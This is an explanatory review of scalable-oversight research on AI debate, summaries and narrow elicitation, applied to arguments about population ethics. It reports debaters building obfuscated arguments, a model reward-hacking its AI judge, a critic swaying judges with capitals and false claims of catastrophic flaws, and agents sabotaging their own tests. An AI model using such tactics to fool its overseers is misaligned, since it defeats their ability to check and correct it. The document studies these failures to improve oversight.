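Wei Dai doubts that people whom an AI has led to a mistaken view about values would later correct it, as scientists often correct their mistakes. Dai worries that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, so their eventual views depend on their starting ones. Western philosophy split into analytic and continental traditions, and within the analytic tradition philosophers confidently defend incompatible positions and seldom change their minds. Dai hopes that people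 left to themselves still make progress over time, but suspects that the process is too fragile to survive much outside pressure.

Population ethics shows how the order in which people become convinced of claims could affect their conclusions. Someone who is first convinced that total welfare is what matters may treat the Repugnant Conclusion as a surprising discovery, while someone who is first convinced that the conclusion is absurd may treat it as a refutation of the total welfare view. The same argument then strengthens opposite views, even if neither person makes a logical error.

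One reply compares our moral theories to Newton's physics. Physicists could see where Newton's theory had been tested, and where it began to fail, long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. An AI might similarly help overseers recognise that a question lies beyond the range where their principles are reliable, which is easier than teaching them a better theory. Overseers would give up whatever the AI could have achieved with the better theory. That is tolerable unless success depends on perfect answers, for example in a contest with other AI systems. Dai objects that we can see our philosophical theories fail on some questions but cannot say exactly where they hold.

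That objection is serious, but a rough boundary may often be enough. Most people have plenty of experience sharing things fairly among a fixed group, but have never had to choose between a thousand excellent lives and a billion barely good ones. An overseer who noticed this would have a reason to distrust a confident answer about the second kind of choice, whichever option it favored.

Another reply distinguishes questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no correct answer until people deliberate and decide what they want. If ethics is the second kind, the danger Dai describes is that people will choose a poor way to deliberate, and better debate techniques would not remove that danger. The researcher who gave this reply accepts that a poor choice could waste most of the value of the future.

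The persuasion experiments are only limited evidence on this question. Most of the AI's effect wore off within months, which suggests that one conversation rarely fixes anyone's view permanently. But someone who consults the same AI every week may come to hold many beliefs that support one another. A more direct experiment would be to give similar groups the steps of the mere addition argument in different orders, wait some months, then show everyone the strongest objections to the view they had reached. If the groups still disagreed depending on the order they had first read the steps in, that would be good evidence for Dai's worry.

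## How little can an overseer read and still reach the right verdict?

Reading only a little of an AI's argument gives the AI fewer chances to steer the overseer, but it also makes the overseer more likely to miss mistakes. In theory, debate can remove much of this risk, because if an opposing AI can find a mistake and point to it, the overseer needs to read only the part in dispute.

### Following one line of argument

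*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI submits a long change to a program, and a second AI claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI traces what the function does, step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a library (a package of ready-made code), saying that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

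Irving and colleagues show how far a dispute can shrink with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to give a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After at most ten splits they are arguing about a single number, say 901, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks that 901 is 17 × 53 and rules for Bob. A range a billion times larger would take only about 30 more splits.

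If both sides play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes the judge is an efficient computer program that never makes a mistake.

The judge doesn't have to know what the disputed step is about. In another example from the same paper, the debaters narrow a proof thousands of pages long to one inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and so the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, because it was unclear how well people check logic in words they don't understand.

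They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two AI players then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when the pixels were random but between only two in the debate. In a version where any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. Comparing that figure with 59.4% gives a fairer measure of how much debate helped.

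### Reading 33 bits of a billion-step computation

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. They used a method called cross-examination, in which one AI writes out every step of its work and the other points to one alleged error.

Their result concerns computations made of logic gates. A gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and produces an output of 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The debate goes as follows:

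1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts all of them or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's value for its output, and Alice's values for its two inputs.
4. If the output is wrong for that kind of gate, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

(Bob can also win by pointing out that Alice's final gate contradicts the answer Alice is defending.)

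If every gate is right, the final answer is right too. So if Alice defends a false answer, there must be an error for Bob to point to, and if Alice is honest, there is none. Naming one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge reads three more bits for the output and inputs. The total is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

For a computation with 2³⁰ gates, or about a billion, the judge reads 30 + 3 = 33 bits, about as much as four letters of computer text. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

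| Gates | Bits the judge reads |
| --- | --- |
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 13 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 23 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 33 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 43 |

For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits in any problem where every bit of the input matters. The upper limit depends on the number of gates: it is 43 bits if that number is the square of the input size, and 63 if it is the cube. The paper's claim that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits, however complex the problem, is therefore too optimistic, though even 63 bits is very little to read.

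The judge saves effort because Alice has to write down a billion values and Bob has to find the wrong one. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest debater plays well. It also assumes that the judge is right about the gate, which is a safe assumption for an AND gate. But in most uses of debate, a person would have to judge a disputed step like "this test result supports the diagnosis". Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many such human judgements a debate would need.

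### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob can win the debate about primes only if he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument so that nobody knows where the error is. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. Alice picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

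1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. But Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. With slightly more careful choices, Alice can keep splitting the steps so that only one small step is ever wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and Bob has one chance in 1,024 of finding the wrong step by guessing.

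The judge may then be unable to tell a dishonest argument from an honest one. Whether or not Alice is honest, she presents a long argument and Bob says it contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks one step at random, it will always hold up in the honest argument and will hold up 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and could construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they studied. They also found that even in honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small step to rule correctly, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

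Obfuscation is not a problem if Alice writes out the whole argument, because Bob can check every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) takes this approach and proves that the honest side then has the advantage even with limited computing power. But an AI's own reasoning may be much shorter than a version people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the longer version could easily be too long for the AI to produce.

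The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposes a different solution, prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

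Barnes and Christiano's simplest example shows why this helps. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to have prime factors, though finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest Alice could claim that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so he gives each a probability of 50%. To win, Alice would have to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factors are either, so Bob wins even though neither of them can find the flaw.

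An honest Alice can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. If every correct argument she can find is too fragile, the judge will reject a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors have since corrected.

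*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a protocol that works on each question. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet this test. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least about a 26% chance of finding one that doesn't. But if Alice says that only 50 papers meet the test, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

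If each paper's correctness depends on further evidence of the same kind, the chance of reaching a false claim is roughly one in four at each level. Across three levels the chance is about 1 in 64, so around 190 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking everything would take 99³, or almost a million, judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better unless it uses some structure in how people judge.

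It is less clear whether AI systems will behave as these theories assume. Guan and Hou trained language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. They report in *When Debate Fails* that the incentives went wrong, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Can an overseer get a verdict and learn nothing else?

The judge of a billion-gate computation learns only the answer and a few values from one gate. Cryptographers have gone further with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

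Suppose two balls look identical to your colour-blind friend, and you want to convince the friend that they are different colours. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, either swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

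In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether this could work for AI oversight, where checking an answer often requires outside judgements or measurements. In one example, an AI has designed a drug and claims the drug passes certain laboratory tests. A possible business partner wants to check this claim, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret.

They prove that this can't be done for every claim of this kind. A cheating AI could pick any molecule and behave exactly as if that molecule had passed. If the results are unpredictable, the partner can catch the AI only by having that molecule tested, and they can't order the test without knowing what the molecule is. This is true even if the partner can spend much longer checking than the AI spent on the original work.

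Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that some claims still can't be checked without revealing the secret.

The problem disappears if the laboratory attaches a digital signature to each result. The AI can then prove that it holds signed results showing that some molecule passed, without revealing the molecule. A doctor could sign judgements about a patient's medical records, and an employer could verify that the patient is fit for work without seeing the records. Everyone has to trust the signer, who does see the private data. A signature also shows only who made a judgement, not whether it was right. If a philosopher signed the statement that adding happy people never makes a world worse, we would know that the philosopher had said so but have no more reason to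 believe it.

The impossibility result shows that some checks require handing over data, but not that overseers ever need to understand why a conclusion holds. "Knowledge" here means information the overseer could not have worked out alone. An employer who reads a complete set of medical records has received all the private data and may understand none of it.

The judge may also learn more than the verdict requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often choose among several honest ways to win, and could pick the one that also leads the judge to believe something beyond the verdict.

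### When the judge is wrong about the step

A judge who checks only one step has to be right about that step. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with 1,000 steps, and the judge would assess 997 of them correctly. If Bob knows which three the judge gets wrong, he can always name one of those, and the judge will reach the wrong verdict every time despite being 99.7% accurate on individual steps.

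A majority vote among several judges can correct random errors, but not mistakes that they all share.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests a way to allow for shared errors. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the judge's answers to any questions, up to that fraction. Alice wins only with an argument that still holds after these changes.

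Much depends on which questions count towards the fraction. Suppose ε is 1% of all moral questions that people normally face. Questions about huge populations make up far less than that, so Bob could replace every answer about them, and Alice could never win a debate about the Repugnant Conclusion. We could instead count only the questions that trained debaters put to judges. But then we would need to know how often people are wrong about those, and Irving notes that debaters might steer towards strange questions that people answer badly.

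In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replies that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help estimate the error rate. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the AI stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this second option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by how much error the AI can tolerate rather than how often people are wrong. Neither option helps much with population ethics, where experts have had decades to think and still disagree.

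The mere addition argument raises a further problem, because people's natural answers to its four small questions contradict each other. If an AI argues for the Repugnant Conclusion from the first three answers, the judge will uphold whichever one its opponent challenges. If the opponent goes first and argues that no number of barely good lives could be better than a thousand excellent ones, the judge will uphold that too. Whichever AI goes first wins, so the procedure can't give a reliable verdict even if both AIs know exactly where the disagreement lies and the judge understands every word.

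Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that debate might work for identifying pictures but fail for complex moral questions, because it wasn't clear that arguments could talk people out of mistaken moral feelings. Their suggested remedies included training the judges and finding out which kinds of question people judge badly. Finding those questions seems more promising for value arguments, because people can notice that their own answers conflict without knowing which one is right.

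### What happens when AI systems learn to win

Judges can also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or rely on information the judge had seen early. This moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

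All four techniques seemed to work, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any one of them. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary debate would probably show a smaller effect. The people in the study read whole speeches, and a debater has much less room for jargon when the judge reads only a gate number and three values.

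Training could make such tricks more common, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn whatever works on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind that tested this with mathematics problems and an AI judge. A single AI rewarded by the judge for its solutions learned to fool the judge. Its scores kept rising, but the share of its solutions that were correct soon peaked and then fell.

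With a critic, accuracy rose further and then levelled off instead of falling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the true answers. If those had been 60% and 80%, for example, debate would have reached 69%.

But the critic also learned to sway the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early experiments, when its criticism had no length limit, it fooled the judge so well that accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit might also prevent some useful criticism.

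More rounds of debate may help. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a 2026 post, reports that when an AI was learning to exploit the judge, adding rounds reduced the problem. But Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference and that one independent criticism gave most of the benefit. They didn't train the debaters to win, which may explain the difference, since rebuttals matter more when someone is trying to mislead the judge. In their experiments, debate helped only when the judge checked the critic's claims rather than merely summarising them, as some AI judges did.

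In the Google DeepMind experiments, people judged none of the debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to become normal, with AI systems doing the judging while people design the rules, audit the results and improve the procedure. An overseer could then influence millions of verdicts without reading most of the arguments behind them. But the researchers needed the correct answers to the mathematics problems to see that accuracy was falling. For tasks without clear answers, they suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of known answers. If the debates were about values, someone would still have to find out whether that judge was right.

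## What does an overseer lose by reading only a summary?

A debate judge can decide after reading very little because an opposing AI looks for the part that matters. Usually, no opposing AI checks a summary. One AI decides what to leave out, and an overseer who reads nothing else has trouble noticing that anything is missing.

### Judging books without reading them

OpenAI trained versions of its language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of how people could oversee AI on work that is hard to judge. To rate a summary, a person normally has to read the book, which took OpenAI's raters over 12 hours on average.

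Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this with a simple form of amplification:

1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages.
2. The model summarised each passage.
3. It summarised groups of these summaries, then groups of the results, until one short summary was left.
4. For a sample of these steps, people wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two by the model, and the researchers trained the model on their work.

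People compared each summary only with the text it was made from. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

The researchers had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 about 5% of the time and a 5 about 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. They also scored lower than the model's work on any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

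Some of these mistakes would be hard to spot for an overseer who reads only the summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. A love or a grudge that builds up through many small details can also disappear, because no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary.

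The model also filled gaps from memory. When the researchers changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the model still called the villain Voldemort. An AI summarising a new argument about population ethics might similarly turn it into a familiar one, and an overseer who knew the familiar version would find the summary convincing.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters consult the original text when the lower-level summaries are contradictory or confusing. That would catch some errors, but it could miss a false marriage proposal in a summary of a Jane Austen novel, because raters wouldn't find it confusing.

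GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they should make fewer mistakes of this kind. People still read at the same speed, though, and AI systems now produce far more for them to read.

### A grammar in 150 tokens

In July 2026, researchers tested whether summaries could help people oversee research done by AI. They imagined a developer whose AI agents have produced 10,000 pieces of safety research, and who must use that research to decide whether the next agent is safe to release.

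The experiment used invented languages as a stand-in for research findings. A strong model saw 100 phrases with their English translations, worked out the grammar and wrote a short summary of it. A weaker model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. Every model had a glossary, so the summary only had to explain the grammar. The table shows the average results over 48 languages. The best summary was at most 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words.

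| What the weaker model read | Phrases translated correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Best summary | 43% |
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Both | 50% |

The difference between 43% and 40% is within the margin of error, but reading both clearly helped. Summaries of the wrong language did not help, so the weaker model was using the summary's content. The best summary was more useful than the complete rulebook from which the researchers had built each language, because it put the rules in a form the weaker model could apply. A good summary can therefore help even an overseer who has the full text.

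A model that was good at the task was not necessarily good at summarising it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly when it had the examples, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 99%. But Sonnet's best summary helped the weaker model only as much as about 15 examples would, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. The AI that does the best research may therefore not write the best report on it.

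Checking a translation required less ability than producing one. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with the summary than with the glossary alone, but the summary raised its accuracy in judging whether a translation was correct from 51% to 64%. This was still poor, since guessing would have scored 50%.

The researchers also gave some of the examples the wrong word order. Even when half the examples were wrong, Sonnet still stated a definite word order, while Opus often declined to. Declining is better than false certainty, but it doesn't tell the reader that the evidence conflicts. For one language with a fixed word order, Opus wrote that the subject, object and verb could come in any order. A reader would have concluded that the language's word order was flexible, without knowing that half the examples contradicted the other half.

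The researchers acknowledge that this shows little about human oversight, because the readers were AI models and the experiment assumed an honest summariser. Summaries may also leave out rare findings, which would barely lower average accuracy. If a grammar rule affects 2 phrases in 100, leaving it out lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. But in a collection of 10,000 safety reports, the two that describe an agent sabotaging its own tests could matter more than all the others.

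### Grading a summary by what its reader can answer

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the AI oversight organisation Transluce, has proposed a way to grade AI assistants that help people oversee other AI systems. One such assistant reads large numbers of records of an agent's actions and helps a person find out, for example, whether the agent has been cheating on its tasks. After someone uses the assistant, an examiner asks them probing questions about the system they are overseeing, and the assistant gets a better grade the more questions they answer correctly. In Steinhardt's scheme, overseers want to know what a system did, what it could have done in other circumstances, and why.

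A transfer test grades an assistant by how well its user can apply what they learned to new questions. If developers trained a summariser on the results, it would get no reward for a summary that people liked but learned little from. The method could work for value arguments too. For example, an examiner could ask the user what changes in the mere addition argument if everyone in world B has a welfare level of 70 instead of 80.

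In the book project, Wu and colleagues tried using their summaries to answer questions about books and films, but GPT-3 did extremely well with no summary at all, apparently because it remembered the stories. Such a test therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without the summary. Otherwise, a philosopher who already knew Parfit's argument would make any summary of it look excellent.

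The other problem is that a summariser can tailor its summary to the test questions. In a small trial with 100 questions, the researchers answered 29 correctly from summaries written with the question in mind, but only 10 from ordinary ones. This helps overseers who know what they want to ask. But a summariser given the test questions in advance can include those answers and leave out everything else, so whoever tests the summary should keep the questions secret until it is finished.

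Someone also has to know the original well enough to write the questions. If an argument is too long for one person, several people could each write questions about a part, but they might all miss a flaw in how the parts fit together. Steinhardt suggests comparing competing summaries. If one leaves out something important, the writer of a rival summary can point this out, and people should then prefer the rival summary. The summary's writer then has an opponent again, but this works only if the opponent finds the omission. Steinhardt leaves open how to evaluate assistants when human judgement is unreliable, as it often is on questions of value.

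### What a summary of a value argument has to keep

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) sets out criteria for a faithful outline of an argument. The outline must include the conclusion, every stated premise and any unstated premise the argument needs, and it must leave out anything unnecessary. An outline can meet all these criteria without mentioning any objections, but an overseer also needs to know which premise people dispute, what the strongest objection is, and who disagrees and why.

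Here is a summary of the mere addition argument that tries to do all this:

> Adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a world worse, and making a world more equal while raising its total and average welfare makes it better. So a larger population with lower welfare can be better than a smaller, happier one. Repeating these steps implies that a billion lives barely worth living can be better than a thousand excellent ones, which many philosophers find unacceptable. Some reject the first premise because adding people can lower average welfare. Temkin questions an unstated premise, that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Others accept the conclusion.

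The first two sentences alone would summarize the argument accurately. They would also be much more persuasive than the whole paragraph, and a reader would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The contents of a summary can affect what people believe. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock search results on four debated topics to 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none.

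There is more evidence about AI summaries of political debates, opinions and scientific papers than about summaries of philosophy. The most relevant comes from *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether summaries of two European Parliament debates preserved opposing arguments. It scored support for each proposal from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the arguments for and against it balance. In one debate, seven proposals scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the transcript, but between 0.82 and 1.00 in a summary by Claude Haiku and between 0.52 and 0.90 in one by the larger Claude Sonnet. Standard measures of summary quality, which compare wording and meaning, hardly reflected the difference.

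Part of this shift comes from the scoring method. Each extra argument on one side counts for less than the one before, so a proposal with many arguments on both sides scores close to 0.5 even if one side has twice as many. Under the formula, 30 arguments for a proposal and 15 against give 0.52. A summary that kept the same ratio, with 6 for and 3 against, would give 0.62. But this can't explain scores around 0.9, which are possible only if the opposing arguments have almost no weight left. So Haiku's summaries do seem to have lost most of the opposition to these proposals, while the evidence that Sonnet's did the same is weaker. The researchers had asked only for a comprehensive summary, and a request to include the main objections might have worked better.

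Summaries also tend to underrepresent people with unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models' summaries of 1,000 people's opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 people's accounts of how AI had changed their lives. The summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For randomly chosen groups, the gap was at most 0.002. These differences are small, and the scores came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters.

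The same work found a similar gap for people with unusual reasons, such as someone who favoured tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Most of these people did not think their views were unusual. A summary could therefore accurately report how many people reject the Repugnant Conclusion but omit the rarest reason for rejecting it, which might be the best one.

It may help to work out who disagrees about what before writing a summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tried this with film reviews. The researchers recorded whether each critic liked the plot, the acting and so on, used a formula to find the overall assessment that conflicted least with the critics' views, and then had a model write it up. Some strong models, such as GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without this step, but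 others did much worse. However, the formula produces a compromise. "Mixed views on the plot" is fine for a film, but an overseer of a value argument needs to know what each side thinks and why.

A summary can also drop the qualifications from a premise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in those by expert writers. Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Some of the changes were minor, such as putting a result in the present tense, and the models are now old. In a value argument, though, a change as small as turning "no worse than" into "at least as good as" can hide the disputed step.

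Newer results are more encouraging. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI browsers mostly summarise the news accurately. They also toned down the anger in 56% of angry articles. That may help readers think calmly, but it could also make a serious moral objection sound like a mild reservation.

Overseers could ask an AI to add objections missing from the original text, but asking several AIs may not produce many different ones. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by AI models on 195 debates from the *New York Times*. Of the main arguments people made, 65% appeared in no other essay on the same debate, compared with 3% of those the AI models made.

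Developers can test for these omissions without knowing which side is right. They could ask supporters and opponents of a conclusion to mark the disputed premise and the best objection in a long text, then check whether the summary of that text keeps both. For the mere addition argument, they could check whether the summary mentions Temkin's doubt about "better than".

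## What narrower questions could overseers answer instead?

A summary that keeps the disputed premise still leaves the overseer to decide whether to accept it. When an argument about values has divided able philosophers for decades, it may be better to ask overseers an easier question. Without settling the argument, they could judge whether it stays within cases people understand, whether people are safe and free to keep thinking, or whether the AI is behaving acceptably.

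### Is the theory being used where people have tested it?

Wei Dai and Geoffrey Irving debated this idea in the comments under *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The paper's safety case concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and learns through debate. It excludes questions that involve value judgements, but it still relies on people answering the debaters' small questions well. Dai asked what would happen when those questions were unlike any people had considered before.

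Irving, then chief scientist at UK AISI, suggested turning parts of the unfamiliar subject into formal rules, which people could check against familiar cases. Dai answered that formal solutions to philosophical problems tend to look good until someone examines them closely, and gave decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical theory of learning from evidence) as examples. Irving drew the opposite conclusion from the same examples, because both theories are useful over a limited range, just as Newton's physics is still useful although it is wrong.

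Irving's proposal builds on this comparison:

1. People have a theory, A, that works over some range of cases.
2. Outside that range a better theory, B, is correct. The AI discovers B, but people cannot reach it even with the best oversight methods.
3. People do know roughly where they have tested A.
4. When an argument relies on A outside that range, a debater points this out, and the overseer treats the question as unresolved.

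Newton's formula for kinetic energy, the energy of a moving object, shows why this can work in physics. The formula's result is 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, 19% too low at half, and 69% too low at nine-tenths. A physicist in 1850 knew nothing of relativity but could have known that nobody had tested the formula at such speeds.

At best, overseers could accept an AI's advice about a town's budget and decline its advice about populations of a billion.

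But, as Dai objects, it is much harder to say where a moral theory's range ends. Every round of the mere addition argument changes population and welfare in the same proportions, so an overseer who accepts the first round and rejects the twentieth has no growing error like the one in Newton's formula to show where to stop. If Temkin is right about "better than", even the first round is unsafe.

An AI might help decide which of a human judge's answers to trust. In Irving's protocol for human error, researchers freeze a copy of the debater Bob once the topic is known, and call the copy Cliff. For each question that reaches the human judge, Cliff either accepts the judge's answer or flags it as unreliable. Cliff starts from the same frozen state each time, so its standards cannot change during the debate. The researchers also test Cliff on a sample of ordinary questions. If they assume people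 are wrong at most 1% of the time, Cliff is allowed to flag about 10 answers in a sample of 1,000.

As in Irving's basic protocol, the limit does little for rare topics, because Cliff could distrust every answer about huge populations without reaching it.

Irving admits that this approach means people go without theory B. If B showed how to weigh the number of people against the quality of their lives, people would have to plan without that knowledge. In the worst case, they would have to compete with AI systems that do use B. Irving considers this less likely than Dai does, but far from negligible.

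### Are people safe, and free to keep thinking?

Overseers could also leave a value question to their later selves and check only that those later selves will be in a good position to answer it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this approach in the appendices to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where they compare people to the diamond in the vault. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want.

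For this, overseers need only narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers to questions that they already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. When overseers see healthy people on a screen, for example, they need to know whether the ordinary explanation is true. The video could be fake, the people could be actors trained to look happy, or tiny computers could be controlling their neurons. The AI doesn't have to explain how any of these tricks works, as long as it doesn't say that the ordinary explanation is true.

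The AI also does not have to correct people's theories. Suppose its overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. The AI can leave them ignorant of viruses, but if someone poisons ten guests at a party, it should not blame miasma. The AI can also ignore most borderline cases, because something has already gone wrong if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy.

The report turns this into guidance for a powerful AI through a chain of delegation:

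H₀ → H₁ → H₂ → … → Hₙ

1. Today's overseer, H₀, asks the AI about possible versions of themselves 24 hours from now, and picks the one they would most like to hand decisions to. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, H₀ will probably pick the one who has eaten.
2. The AI predicts whom that person, H₁, would pick next, and repeats this many times.
3. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain, Hₙ, would like best.

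Each person judges only what happens in the near future, and by the end of the chain someone may be wise enough to judge the rest. The AI only has to realise that Hₙ, the last person in the chain, would not want people to end up dead or powerless. So it protects people, gathers resources, and waits for them to decide how to use those resources. It doesn't need to predict what Hₙ will think about population ethics.

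With Parfit's worlds, this means keeping both a small, very happy future and a vast, barely happy one possible. If the vast one is better, waiting does harm, because billions of worthwhile lives start later or never. Christiano has argued elsewhere that delay matters little in the long run, because our decisions might move the settlement of space by decades, while the astronomical events that limit what we can reach take billions of years.

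The plan assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans, and that the people in the chain reason sensibly. It also assumes that people will be content with AI systems that mostly follow today's moral views while everyone works out what they want. Most importantly, it assumes that the AI answers the narrow questions honestly. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a method could guarantee this even in the worst case.

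The main objection is that people's values could go wrong slowly, without anything looking wrong on a particular day. If each daily handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unnoticed and irreversible wrong turn, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 69%. The report's argument for accepting this risk is that people already run it, since their choices today shape who will be deciding tomorrow. That is fair, but rapid technological change could make each handover riskier than before.

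Someone could also steer the chain deliberately. In the report's example, a person watches a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devotes their time to making paperclips. The proposed safeguard compares this person with versions of them who saw other adverts. If nearly all of those versions think a world full of paperclips would be bad, the AI should disregard the one who likes it.

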